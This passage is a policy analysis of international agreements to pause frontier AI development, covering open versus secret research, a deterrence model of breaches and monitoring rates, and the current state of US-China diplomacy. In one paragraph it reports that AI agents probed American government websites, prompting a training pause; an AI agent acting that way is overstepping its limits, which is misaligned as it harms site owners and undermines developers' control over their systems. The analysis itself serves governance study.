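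A different reader asked what would happen if the cleared researchers found the dangerous algorithm themselves. Both governments would then know it, and either could run it in secret. The critic conceded that this would still be terrible, and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 percent, but thought it better than telling the whole world. The critic saw delay as the purpose of secrecy. Someone who expects regulated research to go well has much less reason to accept restrictions on speech for the sake of that delay.

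Readers also pointed out that nobody can take back a published method if the agreement collapses, and that people could use new methods to improve open-weight models they already have. This seems the most serious objection. An open research policy is much safer when outsiders have no good model to apply the methods to, so its safety depends on governments having kept the weights of capable models secret beforehand.

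Another objection was that the plan's covert project takes more than a decade to do work that a race would finish in about a year. The authors answered that the project would have far too few chips to go faster. They also have reasons not to let the agreement run much longer than a decade. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that falling compute requirements could eventually make dangerous training possible on academic hardware. Stopping that completely, it says, "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions". Plan A therefore relies on finishing in time, whereas the 2025 draft relies on restricting research.

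### How long would rivals have to respond?

A pause between rivals also has to leave each of them time to react if the other cheats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled how this time shrinks. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop advancing at or around the point where AI automates machine learning engineering. If the follower secretly resumes, it progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of know-how from the leader. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

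The countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that breached the pause later would catch up faster. Catching up would take 8.6 months if the breach began after one year and 5.7 months if it began after two, even though the visible gap in capability would not have changed.

Let C be the value to a country of mutual restraint, T the value of a breach that succeeds, and R the value of an open race. Inspectors detect a breach at an average rate of m per month, and it takes w months to succeed. The chance that they miss it is e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

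C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw))R + e^(−mw)T

or, rearranged,

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w

Each country will spend at most C − R on monitoring. Gan sets C at 2.5, T at 3.2 and R at 1, and assumes that monitoring at level m costs 27m, so neither country will pay for a level above 1.5/27, or 0.056. With these values, deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383/w, where w is the number of months a breach would take. Both conditions can hold only while w is at least 6.9 months, which is true until month 18.9 of the pause.

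| Assumption changed | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.9 months | Never |

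The pause in the model lasts 36 months, and by 31.8 months the scheduled restart would come before a breach could succeed, so that limit does not mark a collapse. The other dates depend on invented values for C, T, R and the cost of monitoring, and Gan says they are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. All three main limits assume that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breach by the leader. If growing compute shortens that time too, the 18.9-month limit could fall to 12.4 months.

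Deterrence in this model is also fairly weak. With the minimum monitoring needed to make cheating unprofitable, a breach still succeeds 68 percent of the time. A government that feared extinction would want a much better chance of detection.

The assumption about compute matters most for a covert project. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors track every new chip, and the agreement's council could limit annual production. A project with a fixed stock of hidden chips would gain little from growth elsewhere, so its opponents' response time should shrink more slowly than the model implies. The problem would remain for a government that found a way to misuse its declared chips.

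Controls on people that reduce diffusion give the leader more time. In the model, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Plan A would have the opposite effect, because open research tends to make rivals more alike, and nearly equal rivals have less time to respond. Plan A's pause is also meant to last five years, so it would need much better monitoring than the baseline assumes.

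Witnesses can supply some of that monitoring. If 50 people know about a secret project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a year, they produce about 0.042 findings a month. Deterrence at the start of the pause requires 0.032. Ten such people produce only 0.008, about a quarter of the required rate. These estimates assume that every report is true and that other governments believe it. Even so, a country that automated its secret research would remove witnesses, and its rival would have to replace them with inspections.

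### Where would an agreement start now?

An agreement signed in October 2026 would at first most resemble a halt imposed before models can do research. AI agents still fail most long research tasks, and people choose nearly all the research questions. But open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so this could change quickly.

No such agreement is close. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at a summit in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A few days later, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). The incident channel could build some trust, but it does not limit what either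 country trains.

Companies have gone further than governments, but only in restricting themselves. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed American government websites. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) says the company will resume when it is confident that it has additional safeguards. A developer can evidently stop at short notice, but its competitors don't have to stop too, and a pause in training does not restrict existing models.

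*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology to monitor data centres would take one or two years to prepare. If governments negotiated for a year and only then began preparing it, an agreement would take effect between late 2028 and late 2029. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will complete projects of several months by the middle of that year. At the current pace of diplomacy, a regime is therefore more likely to begin after models capable of research exist than before.

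When an exclusive regime begins, there might be only a few guarded models, or there might be copies all over the world. Governments can influence which of these happens without waiting for a treaty, by requiring better security for the most capable models and stopping companies from publishing their weights. The staged version of the 2025 draft starts with measures to build confidence and transparency. Those would help with a later agreement, but they would not keep a model from spreading in the meantime.

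### What would change people's minds?

The AI Futures Project, which supports open research, said it could accept restrictions on what researchers tell one another if there were political support and a way to protect public debate. Its critic, who supports secrecy, admitted that the case for keeping the public informed would be more persuasive if a complete ban on new models never became feasible.

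Better estimates of how much leaks should also matter to both. The project chose openness partly because it thinks methods are extremely hard to keep secret. The case for publishing everything would be weaker if security specialists showed that a project could keep nearly all its methods secret while letting staff go home and speak to overseers. Confining researchers would be hard to justify if most methods leaked even from a sealed site.

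People who expect control to move to models and chips should reconsider if experts kept a large advantage over newcomers when both used the same research-capable model, or if projects with plenty of hidden chips still went to great trouble to recruit experts. Those who want lasting controls on researchers should reconsider if newcomers matched experts in repeated trials.

A breakthrough made without large experiments would be harder to interpret. If someone found a method this way that made training 100 times more efficient, limits on chips would look much less reliable, and the critics of Plan A would have a good argument for restricting research. But if an AI agent had found the method with little human help, restricting human researchers would not have prevented it.
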